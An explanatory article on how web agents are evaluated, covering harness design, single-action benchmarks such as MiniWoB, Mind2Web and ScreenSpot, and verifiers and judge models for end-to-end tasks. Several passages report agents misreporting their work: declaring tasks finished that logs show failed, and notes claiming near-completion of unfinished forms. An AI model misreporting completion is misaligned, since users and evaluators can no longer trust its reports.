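# Testing web agents on whole tasks and on single browser actions

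## What a web agent does and what can be tested

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and operates a browser to carry out an instruction, such as ordering a laptop or filing an expense claim. Researchers test web agents in two main ways. A single-action test covers only one browser operation, or one short interaction with one element of a page. In an end-to-end task, the agent receives a goal, has to find the sequence of actions itself, and is scored on the outcome. An agent can do well on single actions and still fail most whole tasks.

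### The loop

Suppose a person types, "Buy one Norden 14 laptop in silver and ship it to my office." The model cannot operate a browser directly, so the software around it, called the harness, opens the shop's home page, converts the page into input for the model, and sends it with the instruction and a list of permitted actions. The model outputs one action, such as typing "Norden 14" into the search box. The browser executes it, the shop returns a page of results, the harness sends that page to the model, and the cycle repeats. It ends when the model signals that the task is done or when the harness stops the run at a limit on actions or time.

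A few cycles in, the agent reaches the product page, and the text in front of the model might include these lines:

```
[1571] heading "Norden 14 laptop"
[1576] combobox "Colour: black"
[1582] button "Add to Cart"
```

The harness attaches the numbers so that the model can specify which page element to act on. In an example from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the model writes `click [1582]` and the browser presses "Add to Cart". Here that click would work and put a black laptop in the cart.

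Zhou and colleagues also define the loop formally. At step *t* the agent picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>* based on the instruction, the current observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, and all earlier actions and observations. The action moves the website from state *s<sub>t</sub>* to state *s<sub>t+1</sub>*, and the agent receives a new observation *o<sub>t+1</sub>*. The state includes the shop's database, with its carts and past orders. The observation covers only the page address, the open tabs and the content of the active tab, so a page can look right when the order in the database is wrong.

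The formula lets the agent use its whole history, but actual harnesses often provide only part of it. In the 2023 WebArena experiments, the model received the instruction, the current page and the previous action, so it could no longer see what it had read three pages earlier unless the current page still showed it.

In each cycle, BrowserGym, a widely used research harness, also checks whether the agent has completed the task and, if an action fails, sends the browser's error message to the model with the next view of the page. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) shows an agent trying to click the "Google Search" button while an auto-complete menu covers it. The click fails, and the error message gives the agent a chance to try something else.

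Some harnesses also keep notes. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had the model keep a record of facts, progress and obstacles. After each action, the model compared what it had intended with what had happened, then updated the record. With these notes, Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, completed 31 of 165 tasks, up from 23, with no change to the model. The gain is modest, and the notes can be misleading. In some failed runs, the model noted that the task was nearly complete when it had missed a click or never saved a form.

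A score measures a model and a harness together. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in two harnesses and got success rates of 30.3% and 48.0% on the same tasks. The set-ups also differed in how the model received audio and video, and the paper warns against attributing such gaps to the harness alone. Still, quoting either number as "Gemini's score" leaves out important information about how the model was run.

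### What the model sees of the page

Harnesses present a page in three main forms. HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page, is the most complete and by far the longest. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that the raw HTML of some pages exceeds a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The accessibility tree is a shorter outline that the browser derives from the page, mainly for screen readers. It lists each relevant element with its role, text and properties, as in the three lines above. The tree can still exceed 100,000 tokens.

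When a page is too long for the model, the harness has to drop part of it. One of the default methods in AgentLab, BrowserGym's companion toolkit, is to cut the page from the bottom. If this removes the "Add to Cart" button, the model cannot choose it, and the results will still count this as the agent's failure to find the button.

The third form is a screenshot, which shows what the text versions leave out, such as images, colours and overlapping elements. MolmoWeb, an open agent that Ai2 (2026) released in sizes of 4 and 8 billion parameters, chooses its actions from the screenshot. Such an agent may have no element numbers to refer to, so it must give a position on the screen instead. BrowserGym accepts both, so an agent can press the same upvote button with `click("169")` or with a mouse click at x=121, y=197. Researchers call matching an intended action to an element or a position *grounding*.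 An agent with numbered elements only has to pick from a list, while one that uses coordinates can click the neighbouring button if it is slightly off.

How much a screenshot helps a web agent depends on the task. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 934 tasks set on automatically generated websites. Gemini-3-Pro completed 75.9% of them when it had both the screenshot and the page's structure as text, and 59.2% with the text alone. The gap was about 6 percentage points on the easiest of three difficulty levels and about 23 on the hardest. WebForge makes tasks harder partly by increasing their visual complexity, so the gap may well be smaller on plain office software.

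### From one click to a project

A test can take as its unit anything from a single press of a button to days' worth of office work. In the laptop example the units look like this:

| Unit | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Press "Add to Cart" | Finding the right element |
| Interaction with one element | Set the delivery date in a date picker | A few actions, each depending on the last |
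| Subtask | Fill in the shipping form | Several entries, with errors to notice and repair |
| Task | Buy the laptop | Choosing the route, remembering earlier results, knowing when to stop |
| Project | Compare offers, get approval by message, order the laptop, enter it in the accounts | Carrying facts between applications over a long run |

The boundaries are loose, and the wording of an instruction matters as much as its length. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two ways of asking for a weather forecast. One spells out what to type, which button to press and which tab to open, while the other just asks what the weather in New York will be tomorrow and leaves the agent to work out the steps. An agent told to "press Add to Cart" only has to find the button, but one told to buy a silver laptop has to notice that the colour box reads "black" and not press the button yet. When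 Zhou and colleagues collected tasks for WebArena, they wanted goals that nobody could reach in one or two actions, so they considered clicking on the science section of a forum too small a task but accepted posting a greeting there.

An agent needs memory when the facts for a decision are on different pages. One WebArena task is to say when the user last bought shampoo. The agent has to go through the purchase history, open orders to see what was in them, and remember the dates. Repetitive tasks also require memory. Making a personal copy of one named code repository is easy, but to copy every repository that Facebook has published, the agent has to keep track of which ones it has already copied.

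Errors also become more serious. If the agent picks the wrong day in a date picker, the mistake is visible on the screen and another click fixes it. But in the shopping tasks that Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent fills a cart, completes a shipping form, applies a coupon and checks out, and one mistake can spoil everything after it. Some steps, such as confirming the purchase, cannot be undone. Shopping tied with content moderation as the hardest of WebForge's seven domains, with an average success rate of 48.3% across 14 model configurations.

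A test of one click ends after the click, but in a whole task the agent has to decide when to stop, either because the job is finished or because it is impossible. Zhou and colleagues at first instructed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to stop if it believed a task was impossible. The model then judged 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Deleting that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%, a relative gain of about 23%, without giving the model any new information about websites.

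Newer models also have trouble here. Gan and colleagues examined 102 failed runs of GPT 5.5, a 2026 model, and found agents scrolling up and down in loops, abandoning searches, answering too early and leaving forms incomplete. Most of these failures can't occur in a test that ends after one click.

The largest tasks spread over several applications. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 106 workflows on 23 pieces of business software that run in a browser, covering fields such as finance and healthcare administration. All but seven of the workflows involve at least two applications. Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model, took more than 100 steps on 72 of the 74 workflows that need only text. SaaS-Bench counts each workflow as one task, though an office worker would probably see several jobs in it. Moving between applications seems to be hard in itself, since every agent that Kerboua and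 colleagues tested completed a smaller share of tasks that crossed sites than of tasks within one site.

Developers learn very little from "failed" alone when runs are this long, so researchers need terms to describe a run in more detail. A *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent saw and did in one run. In Gan and colleagues' audit, it includes the page address, a simplified copy of the page, the action, whether the action executed, screenshots from before and after, and the final answer. A *checkpoint* is an intermediate or final condition in a task that someone can check separately, such as "the cart holds one silver Norden 14". A *verifier* is the program, judge model or person that decides whether the agent passed a checkpoint or the whole task.

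### How the tests grew

Benchmarks have moved up these levels over about a decade. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents complete web tasks through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. The MiniWoB benchmark, which originated in that work, consists of small artificial pages on which an agent presses buttons or fills in short forms. Deng and colleagues count an average of 28 elements per page and 3.6 actions per task in its later extension, MiniWoB++.

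Mind2Web (2023) uses real websites, with an average of 1,135 elements per page and 7.3 actions per task. Paid workers carried out 2,350 tasks on 137 sites while a tool recorded every page and action. The model being tested receives the goal, a recorded page and the actions so far, and predicts the next action. Because the pages are recordings, a wrong prediction does not change the next page.

WebArena followed a month later with sites that respond to an agent's actions, so the agent has to deal with the results of its earlier clicks. Zhou and colleagues took open-source software for a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system, filled it with data from real sites, and packaged it so that anyone can reset it to the same starting point. The best GPT-4 agent succeeded on 14.41% of the 812 tasks. Five computer science students succeeded on 78.24% of a sample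 of 170 tasks, taking 110 seconds on average. Half of the students' failures were ordinary mistakes, such as giving a travel distance instead of a travel time, or filling in only part of a product's details.

Those figures are from 2023 and are weak evidence of how current agents perform. In November 2026, Kerboua and colleagues reported that the two best agents on WebArena-Pro, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3% of the benchmark's 300 tasks. These are new tasks on 20 other applications, so the percentage isn't directly comparable with WebArena's 14.41%.

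## Tests of a single browser action

To test a single action, researchers have to simplify the interaction between model and browser, and they have done so in different ways. MiniWoB keeps the full interaction but shrinks the website to one tiny page. Mind2Web replaces the website with a recording of a person's visit. ScreenSpot tests only whether the model can find the spot to click.

### Tiny live pages

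A MiniWoB task is a working web page 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with an instruction at the top and a few elements below it. The instruction might be to click the "Okay" button, or to tick two named checkboxes and press Submit. The labels, values or positions change each time the page loads, so memorising where to click doesn't help. The browser executes the agent's actions, and the page changes in response.

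When the agent presses Submit, a script inside the page compares the state of the page with the instruction and returns a reward between −1 and 1. If a short time limit runs out first, the reward is −1, even if the agent has filled in everything correctly. In the original version, the reward for a correct answer also shrinks over time. This matters for training agents by trial and error, but researchers can ignore it when they only want to know whether the agent succeeded.

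The script checks only the result, so the agent can complete the task in any way. If it ticks the wrong box but unticks it before pressing Submit, it still passes, so the test measures a little of the agent's ability to correct itself. Many of the tasks also take more than one action. To pick a date from a pop-up calendar, for example, the agent opens the calendar, pages to the right month, clicks a day and presses Submit. The individual tasks in WebSuite, a later benchmark, are similar in scope.

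MiniWoB++ (2018) added harder tasks, with more varied wording and layouts, but kept the tiny page. Recent scores for strong models are hard to find. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't include MiniWoB++ in its results. Nor is it among the tests listed in the system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published with its June 2026 models. These omissions don't show that the models score well on MiniWoB++, but they suggest that developers no longer expect it to distinguish between strong models.

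### Replayed steps

In each Mind2Web item, the agent must predict one step of a recorded task, given the goal, the saved page and the person's earlier actions. Deng and colleagues first remove elements that are invisible or carry no meaning, which roughly halves the average page, to 580 elements. In the training data, the correct element remains on the page for 94.7% of steps, and the rest have no right answer left to choose.

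The model must return an element and an operation. The operation is a click, a typed entry or a choice from a list, and the last two need a value, such as the text to type. Deng and colleagues define four scores:

- *Element accuracy* is the share of steps at which the model picks an acceptable element.
- *Operation F1* measures how far the words of the predicted operation overlap with those of the recorded one. If *p* is the share of predicted words that are in the recorded operation, and *r* the share of recorded words that the model predicted, then F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). For a click, this comes down to right or wrong.
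- *Step success rate* is the share of steps at which both the element and the operation are correct.
- *Whole-task success rate* is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds.

The overall score is the average of each task's average step score, so a task of three steps counts as much as one of fifteen.

Suppose the recorded task is to put a silver Norden 14 laptop in the cart, and the person did it in four steps.

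| Step | Recorded action | Model's prediction | Element | Operation F1 | Step result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type "Norden 14 laptop" in the search box | Type "Norden 14" in the search box | Right | 0.86 | Fail |
| 2 | Click the product's link | Click the product's link | Right | 1 | Pass |
| 3 | Select "silver" in the colour box | Click "Add to Cart" | Wrong | 0 | Fail |
| 4 | Click "Add to Cart" | Click "Add to Cart" | Right | 1 | Pass |

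At step 1 the model predicted the operation "type" followed by "Norden" and "14". All three words are in the recorded operation, which has four words, so precision *p* is 1, recall *r* is 0.75 and F1 is 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86. Over the four steps, element accuracy is 75%, operation F1 averages 0.71, step success is 50% and whole-task success is zero.

Step 3 is a real mistake. In a live shop, it would have put a black laptop in the cart, and the agent would have had to notice and go back. In the replayed test, the harness loads the next saved page, on which the person has already chosen silver, and adds "select silver" to the history. The model then presses "Add to Cart" and gets full credit for step 4. Because each step starts from the correct page and history, a mistake doesn't affect the scores for later steps, but the test also doesn't measure how the agent would handle the consequences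 of its mistakes.

Step 1 has the opposite problem. "Norden 14" would almost certainly have found the laptop, but the entry differs from the recorded one, so the step fails and so does the whole task. An agent that opened the laptop category and filtered by colour instead of searching would also fail. *AdaptAgent* (2024) says a task succeeds only if the entire predicted sequence matches the human one. *ScribeAgent* (2024) argues that such limitations in the evaluation understate its agent's ability, and reports an average rise of 8% in element accuracy and task success, apparently after allowing for them.

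So replayed scores penalize errors too little and wrongly penalize valid alternative routes, and there is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

Operation F1 can be misleading because most recorded actions are clicks. *Ponder & Press* (2024) found that a model that always answers "click" gets an F1 above 80% on every part of the test set, even though it fails every step that requires typing or selecting. It recommends relying on step success, which requires both the element and the operation to be right.

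Two Mind2Web scores are also comparable only if the models saw the page in the same form. In *SeeClick* (2024), the model works from screenshots, and its choice of element counts as correct if the point it predicts falls inside the right element's box. The team behind ScreenSuite, a collection of tests that Hugging Face hosts, warns that Mind2Web is much harder with screenshots alone than with the page's code, so ScreenSuite's screenshot-only results don't match those from other set-ups.

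*AgentBench* (2023) reported that even the best models completed less than 10% of whole tasks, so it used step success as its main measure. *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (2025) added a second model that rates candidate actions before the agent chooses one. Element accuracy rose from 50.9% to 53.0% and step success from 47.1% to 49.2%. These may not be the best scores of 2025, and comparable results for the strongest models of 2026 are scarce.

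When a model's step success rate is near one half, some of the shortfall comes from valid actions that differ from the recording. Nobody knows what a flawless agent would score, so it is unclear how much room the test leaves for separating models. Yuan and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that nearly half of Mind2Web's tasks went out of date within two years. The test is still repeatable because the saved pages still load, but it now measures skill on the web of 2023. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) added trials on live websites because the replayed steps were a poor measure of success on whole tasks.

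### Finding the spot to click

ScreenSpot, released with the SeeClick model, removes the history as well. The model gets one screenshot and a short instruction that refers to one element, and it must return a point on the screen. The scorer checks whether the point lies inside the rectangle that annotators drew around the element. If the "Add to Cart" button runs from x=900 to x=1020 and from y=540 to y=572, a click at (960, 556) passes and a click at (890, 556) fails. Every miss counts the same, whether it lands on harmless blank space or on "Delete account".

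This tests only grounding, and the scoring may ignore which action the model names. *Bel* (2026) uses an existing scoring script that takes only the coordinates, and reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, often copies a fragment of the prompt where the action's name should go. Those answers still count as clicks, though a harness running them in a live browser would probably reject some.

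The original ScreenSpot has 1,272 instructions on more than 600 screenshots from phones, websites and desktop programs, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). ScreenSpot-v2 corrects wrong and ambiguous labels in the original. Top scores on both are now near the maximum. On the original, *Seg2Click* (2026) reports 92.06% for a 9-billion-parameter model trained to mark the clickable area pixel by pixel. On v2, *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 95.60%, and *BiGrounder* (2026) reports 91.8% to 95.2% for two general-purpose Qwen models before any extra training. With 1,272 items, a score of 95% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so much of the ordering among the top scores could be due to chance.

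*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of ScreenSpot built from professional software. People with at least five years' experience of a program went about their normal work and pressed a shortcut key to capture the full screen, then marked a target and wrote an instruction for it. At least two annotators reviewed each item to make sure that exactly one element fitted the instruction. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel, plus three operating systems.

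The average target covers 0.07% of the screen, against 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is the difference between a square 38 pixels wide and one 204 pixels wide. Models that look almost identical on ScreenSpot-v2 come apart here:

| Model | Source | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seg2Click-9B | *Seg2Click* | 94.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | *BiGrounder* | 95.2% | 64.5% |
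| Qwen3.5-9B | *BiGrounder* | 91.8% | 65.2% |
| GroundAnything | *GroundAnything* | 95.6% | 76.0% |

The models' scores differ by less than 4 points in one column and by more than 20 in the other. The model that ranks last on v2 ranks second on Pro.

Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen quickly. The best model that Li and colleagues tested when the benchmark launched in early 2025 scored 18.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.7% and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 79.5%, according to *Section 6*, an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 (in a configuration with fewer safeguards) and 76.9% for its own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. All these scores are without tools.

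Mythos Preview scored 79.5% without tools and 92.8% when it could run Python code during the test. The same access raised Opus 4.6's score by about 25 points. Most of the gain probably comes from enlarging part of the screenshot, because systems that do only that show similar gains. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports that a focused second look adds between 13.9 and 25.2 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, depending on the model.

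*GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) describes how a second look works. The model first sees the full screen and predicts a point. The software then crops an area half the screen's width and height around that point, enlarges it and has the model predict again. If the two points are within 1% of the screen's width and height of each other, the system accepts the second one. Otherwise, another model makes two predictions in the same way, and the system chooses among the predictions according to how well they agree. If they don't agree, the system takes one last look at a joint crop.

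The stronger of the two main models on this test scored 73.69% with one full-screen look. The zoomed look raised this to 82.67%, and the full procedure reached 85.33%, the highest score on the official *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* as of early November 2026, though OpenAI reported a higher figure for GPT-6 Astra in its own announcement. Zooming corrected 184 wrong predictions but made 42 correct ones wrong, often because the crop had cut away the toolbar or panel that identified the target.

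If a web agent's harness shows the model only one screenshot per action, the model doesn't get that second look. The agent's clicking accuracy should then be nearer to the single-look figure, so a developer who plans around the leaderboard score will overestimate it.

ScreenSpot-Pro still separates strong models, with OpenAI's two models scoring nearly 16 points apart, but it may not do so for long. GPT-6 Astra misses only about 115 of the 1,581 targets, and some of those misses may be due to labelling errors like the ones corrected in ScreenSpot's second edition. Anthropic included ScreenSpot-Pro among the tests in its June system card but not in its September 2026 one. Models have more room to improve on UI-Vision, another grounding benchmark for desktop software. Phoulady and Phoulady reached about 72% on it with open models, which did worst on instructions that identify an element by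 its position.

All of the ScreenSpot-Pro items come from desktop software. Buttons on ordinary websites are mostly larger and fewer, so a model that does well on AutoCAD's toolbars can presumably find an "Add to Cart" button too. This is inferred from the difficulty of the screenshots, and the benchmark doesn't test it on web pages.

### The same task with a different date picker

Sites build the same control in different ways. On one train ticket site, the agent picks the fourth of October by clicking it in a calendar, while on another it must type the date in the right format. MiniWoB++ has tasks of both kinds, but each task has its own page and instruction, so a difference in scores could come from these as well as from the control.

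*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) is designed to isolate the effect of individual page controls, such as date pickers. It uses six mock websites in Russian, including a marketplace, a hotel search and a rail ticket shop. A setting changes how each site builds certain controls, with six versions for dates, while the instruction and the conditions for success stay the same. The same conditions work for every version because the site logs the same "date selected" event whether the agent clicks a calendar or types a date. The verifier compares the log with those conditions without using a judge model.

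The benchmark's tasks are short, but they involve more than a single click. One only requires putting any item in the cart, while another, a rail purchase, has seven conditions and counts as failed if a single tariff is wrong. There are 65 original tasks and 87 variants made from 25 of them. Of the variants, 70 swap exactly one control, 12 only switch to a dark colour theme, and 5 change three controls at once.

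For a given agent and control, Emelyanov and colleagues define a sensitivity gap:

Δ = success rate on the original tasks − success rate on their variants

If an agent completed seven of eight tasks with the pop-up calendar and four of the same eight with the typed date, the gap Δ would be 87.5 − 50 = 37.5 points. A gap near zero would mean the agent's skill carries over from one version of the control to the other.

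No one has yet published such a gap. WebPageBench could be used to measure it, but the public leaderboard, which covers 24 combinations of model and harness, pools originals and variants in each score. Even separate scores would need to be read with caution, because each combination ran only once, and with eight tasks a single lucky run moves the rate by 12.5 points. A new date picker also changes the page's structure, the number of actions and the position of everything on the screen, and Δ doesn't separate their effects.

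The leaderboard offers weak evidence that skill depends on form. On the same websites and tasks, Qwen3.8-27B completed between 73.7% and 76.3% of the tasks in harnesses that gave it a numbered list of page elements, and 48.0% when it worked from screenshots alone. However, this comparison changed the harness, not the controls. The drop from ScreenSpot-v2 to ScreenSpot-Pro also suggests that form matters. The same models scored roughly 20 to 40 points lower on ScreenSpot-Pro, although both tests ask them to click the right element, but the software, the instructions and the screen size all changed together. It seems unsafe to assume that an agent that can use one calendar can use another, and nobody has measured how often that assumption fails.

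### Uses and blind spots

Single-action tests remain useful because they are quick to run and easy to repeat. A grounding item takes one call to the model, or a few with zooming, and needs no website, login or reset. In WebPageBench, by comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash took an average of 221 seconds per task in one harness. Stored screenshots also allow experiments that would be impractical on live sites. Phoulady and Phoulady tested whether their rule for consulting a second model was better than chance by replaying their saved predictions with 50,000 random selections of which requests to send to that model. Random selection gained 0.28 points on average, while their rule gained 1.52 with the same number of extra calls.

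The cause of a failure is also much easier to find in a single-action test than in a whole-task test. Of the 232 targets that the full system missed on ScreenSpot-Pro, it missed 117 after the first model's two looks agreed and the system stopped there. In 72 of these, the target lay entirely inside the enlarged crop, so the model was looking in the right area but chose the wrong spot. In 43, the target lay entirely outside the crop, so the first look was already wrong. A developer can work on these two faults separately, but the possible causes of a failed purchase after sixty actions are rarely so easy to separate.

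These tests give clear results, but the tester has already done much of the agent's work by reaching the right page and, in the grounding tests, deciding what to click. ScreenSpot-Pro's annotators made sure that the target was on the screen, whereas an agent on a real site often has to realise that the button it wants is on another page. OSWorld-G, a related benchmark, includes 54 requests whose target is absent, but Phoulady and Phoulady left these out and scored only the 510 with a visible target. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents planned correctly only 86% of the time, even with perfect grounding. Today's models surely plan better, but even a perfect grounding score wouldn't show how well they plan.

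None of these tests measures whether an agent can carry a price or a date from one part of a long job to another, or recover from a mistake it made several pages ago. The agent also doesn't have to judge when a long job is finished. MiniWoB's page ends the run when the agent presses Submit, a ScreenSpot item ends after one answer, and each Mind2Web task, as *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) points out, has a fixed number of steps.

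In WebPageBench, the agent decides whether a task is finished, and the accuracy of that decision varies. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in a harness called OpenManus, declared all 152 tasks finished, but the event log confirmed success on 59%. In another harness, OpenHands, the same model declared 63.8% of the tasks finished, and the log confirmed success on 62.5% of all tasks.

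## How an end-to-end test decides that the task was done

An agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence, as GPT-5.6 Luna's false reports on WebPageBench showed. An end-to-end test therefore needs a verifier that uses other evidence, such as the final answer, the page where the agent stopped, the site's database or the whole trajectory. Each kind of evidence leads to some wrong verdicts, often enough to change which of two agents looks better.

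### What each verifier can get wrong

When the task is to answer a question, the verifier can compare the agent's answer with a key. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) summarises WebArena's rules for this comparison. Depending on the task, the answer must equal the key, contain it, or mean the same thing as judged by a language model. For example, if the task is to find the current price of the Norden 14 laptop and the key is "$899", an exact-match rule rejects the correct answer "899 dollars", while a rule that looks for the key anywhere in the answer accepts the wrong answer "The price has risen from $899 to $949".

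The answer key can also be wrong. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 of WebArena's 812 tasks, though some of the errors were only typos. In one task the key gave 24 orders when the right number was 21, so an agent that counted correctly failed.

For a task such as "Open my todos page" on a code-hosting site, the verifier only needs to check the address at which the browser ends up. The address is a less reliable check when it stands in for some other result, such as the products a page lists. If the task is to show the silver laptops in a shop, one agent might filter the laptop category by colour and another might type "silver laptop" into the search box. Both get the same list of products at different addresses, so a verifier that accepts only one of those addresses rejects the other run. The documentation of ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an audited release of WebArena, describes the opposite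 error. An agent that had to retrieve some data only opened the page containing it, and the original check passed the run because the agent had reached the correct page.

A purchase is recorded in the shop's database, so the verifier can check for a new order with one silver Norden 14 and the office address. This catches an order for a black laptop even if the confirmation page looks fine, and it works whatever steps the agent took to place the order. But such a check can be too literal. If the expected address is "12 Mill Road, Suite 4" and the agent typed "Suite 4, 12 Mill Road", an exact comparison rejects an order that would have arrived. A wrong run passes if the mistake is in something the verifier doesn't check, for instance if the agent orders the right laptop and then tells the user the wrong delivery date.

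An end-to-end test can miss unwanted side effects. While placing a correct order, an agent might overwrite the user's home address, sign up for a paid membership or leave a second order open. A list of conditions that the purchase must meet doesn't cover these mistakes, so the tester has to check for them separately.

An end-to-end test can decide whether the task was done by comparing the site before and after the run. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with replicas of 11 well-known websites, saves each site's stored data at the start and the end and compares the changes with a list of expected values, all of which must match exactly. Since the comparison lists every change in the stored data, a tester can also require that nothing else has changed. That rule needs exceptions, because shops routinely store search histories and recently viewed products, which would otherwise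 make almost every run fail. Someone has to decide for each task which extra changes would bother a user.

Many tasks on live websites have neither a fixed answer nor a database that the tester can open. The cheapest package of flight, hotel and car from New York to San Francisco changes from day to day, and Booking.com doesn't let benchmark designers query its records. For such tasks, a judge model or a person reads the trajectory. If the judge model also reads the agent's closing message, it may wrongly count a filter as applied because the agent said so. For this reason, the rules of OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* keep that message out of the judge's input. But without the message, the judge could pass an agent that opens the right page and reports the wrong price.

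Judges that rely on screenshots can also reject correct runs. Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, points out that some agents now write code to extract data directly from a page. No screenshot shows where the answer came from, so the judge marks it as made up. People reviewing the same screenshots can more easily recognise an unusual but valid route, but they can't see an incorrect database entry either.

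### How often verdicts are wrong

AgentRewardBench (2025) tested verifiers against human experts. The experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories from five web benchmarks, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of 12 judge models and of the benchmarks' own rules. The main measure was precision, the share of the runs a verifier passed that the experts also considered successful. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, later ran their own judge, WebJudge, on the same trajectories:

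| Verifier | Precision |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree | 69.8% |

GPT-4o with the accessibility tree had the best precision of the original judges, but about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. These models are old, and a judge built on a 2026 model may well do better.

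The rules have the highest precision in the table, but they reject many good runs. On WebArena tasks, experts passed 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs and the rules passed 30.8%. For GPT-4o the figures were 42.3% and 25.6%, and for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, 33.3% and 29.5%. GPT-4o was therefore nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL when experts judged the runs, but about four points behind under the rules. The rules can change the ranking in this way because they reject more good runs from an agent that phrases its answers in an unexpected way.

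End-to-end tests still mark some successful runs by newer models as failures. Gan and colleagues reviewed the failed runs of GPT 5.5 in four set-ups on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. In each set-up, they found between 9 and 14 runs that had in fact succeeded, and counting these as passes raised the score by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Some agents had given correct answers in the wrong format. Others had made the right change on the site, but the final rule didn't detect it. In other runs, the agent had reached a valid result and then ended with an action that the rule didn't accept. The reviewers only looked at failures, so their corrections could only raise the score, and the audit doesn't show how many of the passes were wrong.

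WebArena-Verified is designed to reduce such errors without a judge model. The agent has to return its answer in named fields, which include the type of task (retrieving data, changing something or navigating) and whether the task succeeded. The software converts values to a standard form, so "Jan" matches "January". It also reads a recording of the traffic between browser and site, so anyone can rescore an old run without restarting the websites. *WebArena Verified*, the paper on this release, reports that the changes reduced wrong rejections by about 11% for the one agent it tested. The paper describes a "hard" subset of 137 tasks, but ServiceNow's documentation gives 258, so scores on this subset are comparable only if they come from the same version.

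### Why scores fell on Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, the developers of several agents were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues suspected that the test was too easy and built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%, including Browser Use, whose developers had reported a WebVoyager score near 90%.

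Many WebVoyager tasks can be solved with little more than a Google search. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without using the website any further. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the main experiment, agents had to start on the given site and were told not to use Google.

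WebVoyager's judge model was also too lenient, because it often accepted false claims in the agents' final messages. On Browser Use's Online-Mind2Web runs, a WebVoyager-style judge disagreed with people 28.7% of the time. Even if every disagreement had been a wrong pass, these errors would have raised the agent's score from 30% to only about 59%. Unless the judge was much worse on WebVoyager's own tasks, most of the remaining gap must come from easier tasks and shortcuts. *Emergence WebVoyager*, a later audit, adds that ambiguous task wording and differences in how testers ran the benchmark make published WebVoyager scores hard to compare.

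WebJudge, the automatic judge for Online-Mind2Web, works in three stages. A model first lists the requirements in the instruction, such as a location and a minimum rating. It then rates each screenshot for relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a threshold, so that a run with a hundred screenshots still fits into its input. Finally, it decides on the basis of the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions. With o4-mini as the model, it agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. It tends to be stricter than they are:

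| Agent | Success rate, judged by people | Success rate, judged by WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% |
| Browser Use, 2025 version | 30.0% | 26.0% |

The first two rows come from Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* tracker. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scores slightly lower than Operator when graded by WebJudge, but almost eight points higher when graded by people.

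The newest scores are much higher, and outsiders can't check all of them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports 92.8% for that model using only screenshots. Müller, the chief executive of Browser Use, says OpenAI did not publish its judge, its harness or its results for individual tasks. Browser Use reports 97% for its own agent on all 300 tasks. The company built the judge and aligned it with human judges, and it has published the prompts, results and verdicts. Müller attributes the roughly nine failures to unavailable sites, changed sites and ambiguous instructions. If he is right, the benchmark can no longer separate the best agents.

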